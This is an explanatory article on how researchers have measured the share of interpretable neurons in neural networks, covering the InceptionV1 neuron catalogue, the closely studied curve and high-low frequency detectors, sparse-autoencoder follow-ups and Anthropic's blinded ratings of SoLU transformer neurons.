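# Human rating studies of how many neurons are interpretable

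## What it means to call a neuron interpretable

Artificial neural networks consist of many simple units, called neurons, that each turn the numbers they receive into a single number. Some neurons respond to things a person can describe, such as a curved edge or a phrase about music. Others fire for inputs that seem to have nothing in common. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to measure how many neurons people can describe, mostly by showing them the inputs that make a neuron fire and asking whether they can tell what it responds to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Softmax Linear Units* that about 35% of neurons were interpretable in ordinary language models and about 60% in models with a redesigned layer. Another group catalogued the early neurons of the image network InceptionV1 and sorted them into families. Interpreting the percentages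 requires knowing what raters mean when they answer "yes".

### Neurons and activations

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so a neuron that uses it computes max(0, w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the weights and b the constant. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The neuron is silent when its activation is zero and fires strongly when its activation is high. Training sets the weights by adjusting them until the network does its task well, so researchers have to work out afterwards what, if anything in particular, a neuron responds to.

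InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, sorts photographs into categories. Networks of this kind apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so one detector produces a grid of activations, one for each position. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online machine learning journal Distill, uses "neuron" for a single position and "channel" for the whole grid. Rating studies usually treat the channel as one neuron (some papers say "unit"). By that count, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill. Neurons in early layers respond to edges and curves, and those in later layers respond to things like floppy ears and wheels.

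A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Inside the MLP, one set of weights produces a list of numbers, the activation function acts on that list, and another set of weights turns the result back into the form the rest of the network uses. Each position in the list is a neuron.

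In most parts of a transformer, one could multiply the activations by any invertible matrix, undo the change in the next step, and get exactly the same output from the network, so there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. An activation function prevents this because it singles out particular coordinates. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates where an activation function acts. They add that the activation function makes a tidy match between neurons and meanings plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Some other researchers use the word more loosely. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applies "neuron" to the 768 coordinates of the final output vector of BERT, a Google language model, where no activation function acts.

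### Two ways of looking

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most. These top examples are real photographs or passages of text, and they can mislead because things that occur together in the world also occur together in the dataset. *Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, reports experiments showing that neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 responds to curves in a particular orientation. Many of the images that activate it most strongly are clocks, whose faces contain such curves, so a hasty observer would call it a clock detector.

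Feature visualization starts from random noise. A program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces patterned static that activates the neuron but that people cannot interpret, so practitioners penalise fine-grained noise or require that the image still activate the neuron after small shifts and rotations. Most of what appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, which helps to separate what causes the neuron to fire from what merely accompanies those causes.

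The drawback is that the method tends to give one extreme picture. For one InceptionV1 neuron, *Feature Visualization* shows an image that looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. Dataset examples were consistent with this, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Unlike a single synthesized image, a dataset also lets an observer look across the whole activation range, from just above zero to the maximum.

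### One meaning or several

A monosemantic neuron responds to one kind of thing, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described its images as cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that no subtle shared property explains the mixture, because the synthesized images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The list of meanings is therefore unsettled even for this neuron, though both papers describe more than one. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests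 (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text.

A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to dog heads whichever way they face, and although the pictures differ, people have one term for all of them. Whether a neuron counts as responding to one thing or several therefore depends partly on human vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues concede that they cannot entirely rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they find that explanation less simple.

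The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, in one neuron or across many. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If features use these nearly perpendicular directions, they overlap slightly, so the presence of one looks like a faint presence of others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, because they then seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were often present represented only the two most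 important. As features became sparser, such networks represented more of them, with some overlap. A natural example comes from InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues ruled it out by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still got polysemantic neurons. To explain this, they consider a model with one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four features that occur equally often, never together, and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts the token after A correctly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the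 model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up responding to two features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The set can contain many more features than the layer has neurons, so features that share neurons can be listed separately. Much recent work studies these features instead of neurons, although *ConceptTracer* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring single neurons, still describes the interpretability of neurons as a central question of the field.

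### Three claims in one word

Calling a neuron "interpretable" can mean three different things. The neuron is *nameable* if a person can look at examples of inputs that activate it and name a pattern in them. It is *selective* if it responds only to that pattern. The name is *predictive* if an observer can use it to predict how the neuron will behave on inputs that weren't used to choose the name.

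Definitions in the literature often require more than a name for what a neuron responds to. In Olah and colleagues' glossary, a meaningful feature is one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", though it may be noisy, and a pure feature responds to only one such property. *Curve Detectors* breaks the statement "this neuron detects curves" into parts. Curves themselves, rather than something that accompanies them, must cause the firing; the neuron must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; and it must have no meaningful second function.

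An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true of a neuron while others are false. Suppose a researcher runs a million passages through a language model and prints the twenty on which some neuron fires most strongly. All twenty are recipes, and the peak always falls on the quantity of an ingredient, such as half a cup of flour or three quarters of a teaspoon of salt. Anyone would describe the neuron as "quantities in recipes", so it is nameable. Next, the researcher collects every passage on which the neuron fires at all and finds 10,000, of which only 1,500 are recipes, so the neuron is not selective. The others are email headers, football reports and lines of German, which missed the top twenty because their activations were lower. Finally, a colleague writes 100 new recipe sentences, each with a quantity in it, and the neuron fires on only 30. In recipes it responds only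 to fractions, which the description missed even though all of the top twenty passages contained one.

Real neurons can be nearly as bad. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined AlexNet, an older image network, and found a neuron whose 60 top images include 59 Monarch butterflies. The dataset held 1,241 Monarchs. The other 1,182 activated the neuron less than those top images did, and 72 of them didn't activate it at all. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. That figure makes the neuron seem less selective than it is, because Monarchs make up fewer than two in a thousand of the images. If even one in a hundred of the other images passes the threshold, they will far outnumber the Monarchs. But "Monarch detector" is still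 a poor description, because the neuron doesn't respond to dozens of Monarchs.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary neuron and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" both fit those three pictures, so a rater who sees only them can't tell which name is better. The other three pictures show that "pet" is better, because "animal" fits them too but the neuron doesn't fire on them. One score that reflects this is intersection over union, which is the number of pictures where the name applies and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of the two is true. "Pet" scores 3/3, "animal" 3/6 and "dog" 2/3.

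Whether a neuron counts as responding to one concept and nothing else also depends on which other concepts researchers tested. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) measures selectivity as the strength of a neuron's link to one concept divided by the sum of its links to every concept on a list. A shorter list tends to give a higher value for the same neuron.

Testing whether a name predicts a neuron's firing requires new inputs, and names often do badly on them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use the strictest standard, which combines selectivity with prediction: a neuron should fire on all the inputs its name covers and no others. They tested 300 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL whose names, written by GPT-4, had scored near the top on an automatic measure. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the test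 inputs its name covered, and the name covered 50% of the test inputs that made the neuron fire. The study counted any activation above zero as firing, which is harsh on a neuron with a little background noise. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, ran a similar check on an image network. One neuron's top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When an image generator made new pictures for each name, the neuron's activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat.

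The choice of fresh inputs also matters. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests a name on 40 examples that should fire the neuron and 40 that are unrelated to the name. This test can expose a name that is too broad, but it would probably pass "dog", which is too narrow for the pet neuron, because cats are too close to dogs to appear among the unrelated examples.

### The parts of a rating study

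Studies with human raters mostly measure whether a rater can name what a neuron appears to respond to. Elhage and colleagues define an interpretable neuron more strictly, as one whose activations reliably correspond to a coherent property that a person can articulate. They say that checking this for hundreds of neurons would be too slow, since other researchers needed two papers to do it for a handful of curve detectors. They instead ask whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation after a minute or two. They expect some of these interpretations to prove wrong on closer study, and they expect raters to miss some simple patterns in the time available.

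Such a study needs a sample of neurons, a set of examples to show, a rubric (the written rule for a verdict), raters, and a way of counting the verdicts. A volunteer experiment by Gale and colleagues shows how much the result depends on each. They tested all 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, half of the next layer, and nearly all of the output units. For each neuron, they showed 100 synthesized images to five or six paid volunteers, who said whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common. A shared colour, shape or texture counted as a "no", so a perfect curve detector would fail under this rubric. For the convolutional layer, 21.7% of the answers were "yes", but only 4.3% of the neurons got a "yes" from at least 80% of their raters, so either figure could be reported from the same answers.

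Many studies use blinding, so the rater does not know which model or condition a neuron comes from. This matters most when the raters have a stake in the result. In Anthropic's study, the raters were among the paper's authors and were comparing their own design with the standard one. A hopeful rater might accept a vague pattern from the new model and reject an equally vague one from the old. The authors therefore shuffled the neurons and hid their origin, so that any leniency would apply equally to both models.

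Bolukbasi and colleagues did not tell annotators whether ten sentences were top examples or a random draw, which guards against annotators seeing a pattern because they expect one. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by whether they contained a curve, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron.

Blinding makes a comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't correct for raters who are all too lenient, in which case the fractions for both models come out too high. Anthropic's blinded raters saw only passages in which the neuron fired heavily, so they would have passed the recipe neuron, which fires more weakly on email headers and football reports. They also saw no negative examples, meaning cases of the supposed pattern on which the neuron does not fire, unless one happened to fall within the same snippet of text. A neuron that fires on fractions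 but not on whole numbers would look just like one that fires on every quantity. The raters also applied personal standards. When they compared notes after unblinding, one seemed to have held a higher bar than the others and to have been less willing to overlook small activations.

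## The InceptionV1 catalogue: sorting every neuron into families

Chris Olah set out to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1. He and colleagues published the resulting catalogue in Distill in 2020, two years before Anthropic's ratings. It covers the network's first five layers, which hold 1,056 of its roughly 10,000 neurons, and sorts them into families that respond to similar things. Because of how the team made the catalogue, it can't be treated as a very large rating study in which every neuron with a family counts as interpretable and every leftover neuron does not. However, the team also used evidence that Anthropic's raters didn't have.

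### How the team sorted the neurons

For each neuron, the team looked at synthesized images, dataset examples and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. Incoming weights show which earlier neurons raise or lower its activation, and outgoing weights show which later neurons depend on it. The weights can clarify what a neuron detects when the images are ambiguous. For example, the team called some neurons in the fifth layer boundary detectors because their weights show that they combine several signs of a border between objects, including edges, changes of colour and changes from fine to coarse texture. In images alone, these neurons at first look like edge or curve detectors. In the fourth layer, a detector for black-and-white images has large weights that are almost all negative. These come from colour detectors, so the neuron fires when the colour detectors are inactive.

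Many neurons got only a few minutes of investigation, while others became the subject of whole articles. Olah drafted the text, drawing on what his team had learned about the network. Readers can click on a neuron in the online article to see the 50 neurons most strongly connected to it in each neighbouring layer, which offers some protection against cherry-picked examples.

The team sorted neurons into families because they kept finding groups of a dozen or so that seemed to detect the same thing in different orientations or colours. They compared their sorting to Mendeleev's arrangement of the chemical elements, which came before any theory that explained it. The catalogue was much more detailed than the 2017 appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which had described the fourth and fifth layers simply as textures.

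Researchers could also label neurons automatically. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a program compares where a neuron fires with where another network finds a given concept, such as an object, a material or a colour. The program names the neuron after the concept with the highest intersection over union, and the study leaves out neurons whose best score is below 4%. Anyone can repeat this procedure and get the same answer, but it can only choose names from its list of concepts. When Olah and colleagues compared their own labels with those from an earlier version of the method, they found apparent curve and boundary detectors that the program had weakly matched to objects. One neuron that the program matched most closely to cats looked to the team like a detector for whiskers pointing left.

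### The five layers

The layers get larger and their contents more varied with distance from the input.

| Layer | Neurons | Share of the catalogue | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 6% | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 6% | complex Gabor, low frequency, multicolour |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 18% | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | 24% | curves, high-low frequency, black and white vs colour |
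| mixed3b | 480 | 45% | boundaries, curves, fur, small heads |

A Gabor filter responds to an edge or a patch of stripes at a particular angle, and a colour-contrast detector responds to one colour next to a very different one. These two families make up 85% of the first layer, according to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a summary of the catalogue in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The catalogue lists 28 Gabor filters, which is 44% of the layer. That leaves about 41% for colour contrast and about 15%, or nine or ten neurons, without a family. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) copied the count of 28 when they built an artificial set for testing in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*.

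Even the simplest layer has some neurons that don't fit into any family. Olah and colleagues describe this layer's neurons as messier than those in the first layers of other models. They suspect that the training signal didn't reach the layer very well, because InceptionV1 came before some techniques that make deep networks easier to train. A neuron without a family here might just be badly trained.

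The second layer has seven named families and an uncategorised group. Its complex Gabor neurons respond to an edge at a given angle but are less sensitive than simple Gabor filters to its exact position and to which side is dark. This is because each complex Gabor neuron has positive weights from several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including pairs that detect the same pattern with light and dark swapped.

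About a quarter of the third layer (about 48 neurons) could be called line detectors. The layer also has tiny curve and corner detectors and a single detector for very small circles. The shape detectors in this layer aren't very selective. They still fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shape, so a line detector responds to a small curve that touches the line's path.

In the fourth layer, mixed3a, the team found 15 high-low frequency detectors (6% of the layer), which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurry patterns on the other. Another nine neurons (about 4%) distinguish black and white from colour. The layer also has triangle detectors, built from line detectors. Later neurons often seem to use these as detectors for several edges at once, so "triangle" describes what the pictures show better than it describes the neurons' function in the network.

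The fifth layer, mixed3b, was the hardest to sort. It has well over a dozen families. Thirty neurons, 6% of the layer, detect curves or shapes made from them, such as circles and spirals. But Olah and colleagues also report many neurons that can't be described simply by shape or colour and aren't yet specific to any object. Some seem to be precursors to detectors for animal body parts but still respond to many other things.

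The layer mixed3b holds 45% of the catalogue's neurons, so how one counts that layer's neurons has a large effect on any total. Moving a tenth of them from "described" to "not described" lowers the overall fraction described by 4.5 percentage points. The same change in the first layer lowers it by 0.6 points.

### Cataloguing and rating

In a rating study, people answer the same question about each neuron and someone counts the answers. Olah and colleagues instead asked which neurons belonged together. They had no rule for when a neuron counted as understood, and no second person sorted the neurons independently. They also knew which layer each neuron came from and what its neighbours did. They suspect that some families are "real", but they call many others "categories of convenience" or say they have low confidence in them. They sorted the neurons mainly to help researchers find their way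 around.

A neuron can belong to a family without being monosemantic. The catalogue includes double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, and the team thought at least one of them was probably polysemantic. A neuron with a clear meaning might also have no family, because nothing else in the layer resembles it. The share of neurons in families is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share that are interpretable.

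The catalogue describes how the team sorted the neurons. For instance, they placed about 85% of the first layer in two families and identified 15 of mixed3a's 256 neurons as high-low frequency detectors. These figures have no sampling error because the team went through every neuron in these layers. The figures don't measure the share of neurons that respond to only one kind of thing, or the share that a stranger could name from pictures, though forced-choice tests on the same network do measure how well people can predict a neuron's response.

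The figures also don't apply to the rest of InceptionV1. The team started with early layers partly because they are easy to study, with few neurons and only a few calculations between each neuron and the pixels. The cat-and-car neuron in layer 4e is among the roughly 9,000 neurons outside the catalogue. A year later, the same researchers still had no full taxonomy of mixed4a, the layer right after the catalogued ones.

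Working without blinding is especially risky when the aim is to find families, because someone who has seen curve detectors at eight orientations will look for a ninth and may accept a doubtful candidate. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) provides one reason to think that this didn't produce the families. InceptionV1 splits layers such as mixed3a and mixed3b into four parallel branches that don't exchange information until the end of the layer. All nine of the black-and-white vs colour detectors in mixed3a are in one branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in a branch with 96 of the 480. Voss and colleagues put the probability of such clustering by chance at less than one in 10⁸ for the first case and one in 10²⁰ for the second.

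If people had been seeing curves in random patterns, they should have found supposed curve detectors in every branch. The researchers may have known each neuron's branch when they named it, but it's hard to see why that would make them see curves in one branch and colours in another. The result is stronger evidence for the families as groups than for their exact names, because neurons that all detected something closely related to curves would cluster just as well.

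Dey and colleagues tried to recover the catalogue's distinctions automatically. They passed a million images through InceptionV1 and used statistical methods to find the main directions in which the activations of its first two layers varied. They then synthesized images along each direction to see what changed. They looked for seven properties derived from the catalogue: the angle, stripe width and light-dark order of Gabor filters, and four colour contrasts. One method, independent component analysis, recovered all seven in both layers. But the researchers judged the images themselves, knowing what they hoped to see, and they warn about confirmation bias. They also had no predictions for the uncategorised neurons, so their success is not evidence about those neurons.

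### Ten curve detectors under close study

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b show how much work it can take to test a plausible name for a family of neurons. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the family but spent months. They tested each part of the claim that the neurons detect curves, and whether the family covers every orientation.

Synthesized images always showed curves, even when the program had to make the images differ. The researchers then sampled real photographs from neuron 379's whole range, including the negative sums that ReLU turns into zero. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases. Strong activations came from curves like the one in its synthesized image, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Values near zero mostly came from images with straight lines or no arc. The most negative values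 came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

The 800-odd images that Cammarata sorted blind included a fixed number from each band of activation, so strong activations were well represented despite being rare. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve and unrelated. An imperfect curve had at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc. The labels separated well by activation, and when the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve.

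The results are weaker after accounting for how often each activation level occurs. Strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves would come from the far more common cases where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and they chose not to report what share of all curves the neuron detects. Instead, they multiplied each activation level by its frequency, so a level of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases counts as much as a level of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total output.

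Cammarata and colleagues think the other 45% comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that cause the neuron to misfire. After labelling hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were really there. The researchers then visualized which neurons in the previous layer had driven neuron 379 on each image, and found subtle curves in many images he had labelled as unrelated. They suggest that the neuron is better than a person at spotting curves. They may be right, but the check isn't independent of the neuron. The previous layer has its own curve detectors, and a picture of what they contributed will tend to look curved whether or not the photograph contains a curve.

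Drawings avoid the problem, because whoever makes them knows what they contain. The researchers drew curves with a range of orientations and radii, and some produced activations 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, and the response grew as the researchers made the corner rounder. Each neuron responded most strongly to a particular orientation, and as one stopped firing, the next started. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

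In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also used what they had learned to build a replacement network, setting its weights by hand instead of by training. Its curve neurons respond to drawn curves of different radii and orientations in much the same way as those in the trained network.

All this is strong evidence that the family's name is right. Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics at first glance, and argue that a quick look is usually enough to find a family's main function. If so, the neurons that were studied for only a few minutes may mostly have the right names too. But curve detectors were a favourable case, since the team chose them for being only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that nearly everyone accepts.

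Neuron 406 in mixed4a appears at first to detect upward-facing curves, with some confusing responses at two other angles. Dataset examples show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so "tilted circle" is a better description. Cammarata and colleagues use it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

The high-low frequency detectors are a harder test, because nobody had expected a network to contain them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) applies much the same methods to all 15. They often fire where a sharp object stands against a blurred background, but they also fire for a watermark's text or for brushed metal beside a shiny screen, so they are not simply boundary detectors. Using drawn patterns, the researchers confirmed that each detector has a preferred orientation and that together they cover the full circle. They also found similar neurons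 in three other image networks. These 15 detectors and the ten curve detectors make 25 closely studied neurons, or 2.4% of the catalogue.

### Features that the neurons didn't show

The ten curve neurons in mixed3b covered some orientations poorly, and the double curve detectors only partly made up for this. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for detectors of these orientations with sparse autoencoders, which can find features that a layer spreads over several neurons. She trained them on the same five layers, but used only one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b.

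The autoencoder for mixed3b found features that closely matched the known curve neurons, and others that filled several of the gaps. Gorton tested them with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. The network already represented the orientations in those gaps, but no single neuron did, so someone going through the layer neuron by neuron would miss them.

Gorton also found a role for neuron 44 in conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not categorise. The neuron looked quite polysemantic to her. The autoencoder split its activity among several features, including changes in brightness along different directions, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. One of the brightness features was fairly monosemantic, and neuron 44 contributed more to it than any other neuron.

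Neurons assigned to a family could also be mixtures of features. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side. The autoencoder separated a general boundary feature from one for boundaries with fur. Neuron 359, a double curve detector, split mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the remaining double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger, as expected if the neuron combines two features.

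These results undermine the inference from "we can't categorise this neuron" to "this neuron does nothing we could understand". Neuron 44 still responds to several things, and a rater who saw its dataset examples would be right to call it polysemantic. A neuron that has a family may also not represent a single feature, since neuron 359 has one but looks like a mixture of two features. The catalogue never counted the missing curve features, because no neuron represented them.

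Gorton's evidence isn't enough to correct the catalogue's figures. She presents selected examples, and although she believes they reflect a general trend, she doesn't try to show it systematically. She also judged the features herself, without blinded raters. However, she sampled images from ten evenly spaced intervals of each feature's activation range, so her description of a feature rests on more than the images that activate it most strongly.

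The interpretable share would be harder to define for features than for neurons. The first five layers of InceptionV1 have a fixed total of 1,056 neurons, but the researcher decides how many features an autoencoder can have. Gorton allowed two to eight times as many features as neurons, depending on the layer. Many features may also be dead, meaning that they rarely or never activate, and the interpretable share would depend on whether these were counted. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) cites an autoencoder with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive.

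## Anthropic's blinded ratings of transformer neurons

Elhage and colleagues changed the activation function in a transformer to make its neurons easier to understand. With the old design, they had made almost no progress on the early MLP layers despite a lot of effort. To compare the two designs, they had to count the interpretable neurons in each, which required a strict rule for when a neuron was understood. The InceptionV1 team could manage without such a rule because they weren't comparing their network with anything.

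### The softmax linear unit

Transformers often use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to almost nothing. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses the softmax function instead, so that SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x). Written out for neuron i, this is

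SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The sum runs over all the neurons in the layer, so the factors that multiply their inputs add up to 1, and when one factor rises, the others must fall. A neuron whose input is 3 higher than another's gets a factor about 20 times as large, so a few neurons with large inputs can suppress the rest of the layer.

The table shows the effect on a layer of four neurons. The first three sets of inputs are examples from Elhage and colleagues, and the fourth makes comparison easier.

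| Inputs | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 4.0, 0.8, 4.0, 0.8 | 1.9, 0.0, 1.9, 0.0 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4.0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. The first could represent a feature that the network keeps on a single neuron, and the second a feature that it spreads over four. After GeLU their lengths are 4.0 and 3.9, so it makes little difference whether the network uses one neuron or four. After SoLU their lengths are 3.8 and 1.0, so if later layers need a strong signal, training should favour putting the feature on one neuron. SoLU should therefore discourage superposition, which depends on spreading features over shared neurons.

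In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a drop, because a network that can't share neurons among features can represent fewer features.

### Why the team added a layer norm

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer norm after SoLU. A layer norm subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number, then divides by the standard deviation. It usually also applies a learned scale and shift, which the examples here leave out. With this addition, SoLU models of every size performed about as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

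SoLU and GeLU models can perform equally well but work differently inside. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes model stitching experiments, in which a learned linear map connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Pairs of SoLU models worked better together than pairs of GeLU models, and stitching exposed differences between the designs that tests on language tasks did not easily show.

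The team added the layer norm because they thought it would fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, but they later came to believe that it also let some superposition back in. If four neurons receive (4, 0, 0, 0) for one input and (1, 1, 0, 0) for another, SoLU turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which makes the two-neuron feature much weaker than the single-neuron one. The layer norm then turns them into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which have equal lengths. This largely removes the penalty for spreading a feature over several neurons, at least when no strong single-neuron feature is present.

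### The design of the experiment

The team trained an ordinary model and a SoLU model at each of five sizes, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The largest had about 50 billion parameters. They also trained a 16-layer control model that had the extra layer norm but not SoLU. They sampled 60 neurons from each of the 11 models, for a total of 660.

For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. The software coloured these tokens in shades of red by activation so the rater could skim for a common theme. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The rule could be narrow or broad, and the instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples.

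Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, three of the paper's authors, were the blinded raters. At one or two minutes per rating, 660 ratings take 11 to 22 hours.

### The results and their precision

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters judged about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%. The share for the 16-layer control was about halfway between those for the ordinary and SoLU models.

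Each of these percentages is based on only 60 neurons. The margins of error below come from the standard formula for a proportion, not from the paper, and assume that each neuron received one verdict, independent of the others. The standard error for a share p of n neurons is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.35 and n = 60, this is 6.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. The true share in one ordinary model could easily be 25% or 45%.

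| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU and ordinary, any one size up to 40 layers | 25 | 8.8 | 8 to 42 |
| SoLU and ordinary, four sizes up to 40 layers pooled | 25 | 4.4 | 16 to 34 |
| SoLU and ordinary, 64 layers | 9 | 8.8 | −8 to 26 |
| Control and either 16-layer model | about 12 | 9.0 | −5 to 30 |

The pooled gap is almost six times its standard error, so chance in which neurons were sampled can't plausibly explain it. A single model size would have given much weaker evidence. At 64 layers, for example, the gap is about as large as its standard error. If each neuron received one verdict, the raters judged 25 SoLU neurons and 20 ordinary ones interpretable, a difference of five.

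These margins account only for chance in which neurons were sampled. They don't account for differences between training runs, though a similar gap at four model sizes makes it unlikely that one unusual model produced the result. They also don't account for the raters' standards, and one of the three raters was stricter than the others. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, expresses a wish to see the experiment repeated with a larger sample.

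The control does not establish how much of the gain comes from SoLU itself. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the layer norm alone may provide some of the benefit but not all. The control covers only 60 neurons, so its share is compatible with the layer norm providing almost none of the benefit or almost all of it. The comparison between ordinary models and models with both changes is solid, but the evidence for SoLU's separate contribution comes from one control at one model size. The percentages also do not cover any model with SoLU but without the layer norm, although preliminary experiments had suggested that such models were much more interpretable.

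OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* supports the more general claim that the activation function matters. It reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of automatically written explanations. Those scores don't depend on a human rater's impression of highlighted text.

### What the SoLU neurons responded to

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models qualitatively, without comparing them with ordinary models. In the one-layer model, they could check their interpretation of a neuron against its weights, which the raters couldn't do. A neuron in that model affects the output only by raising or lowering the probabilities of possible next tokens, and the weights show these effects directly, apart from complications due to the layer norm. One neuron appeared to fire on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of mixed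 letters and digits. Consistent with this, its weights raised the probability of random-looking strings with mixed capitals and lowered that of common English words.

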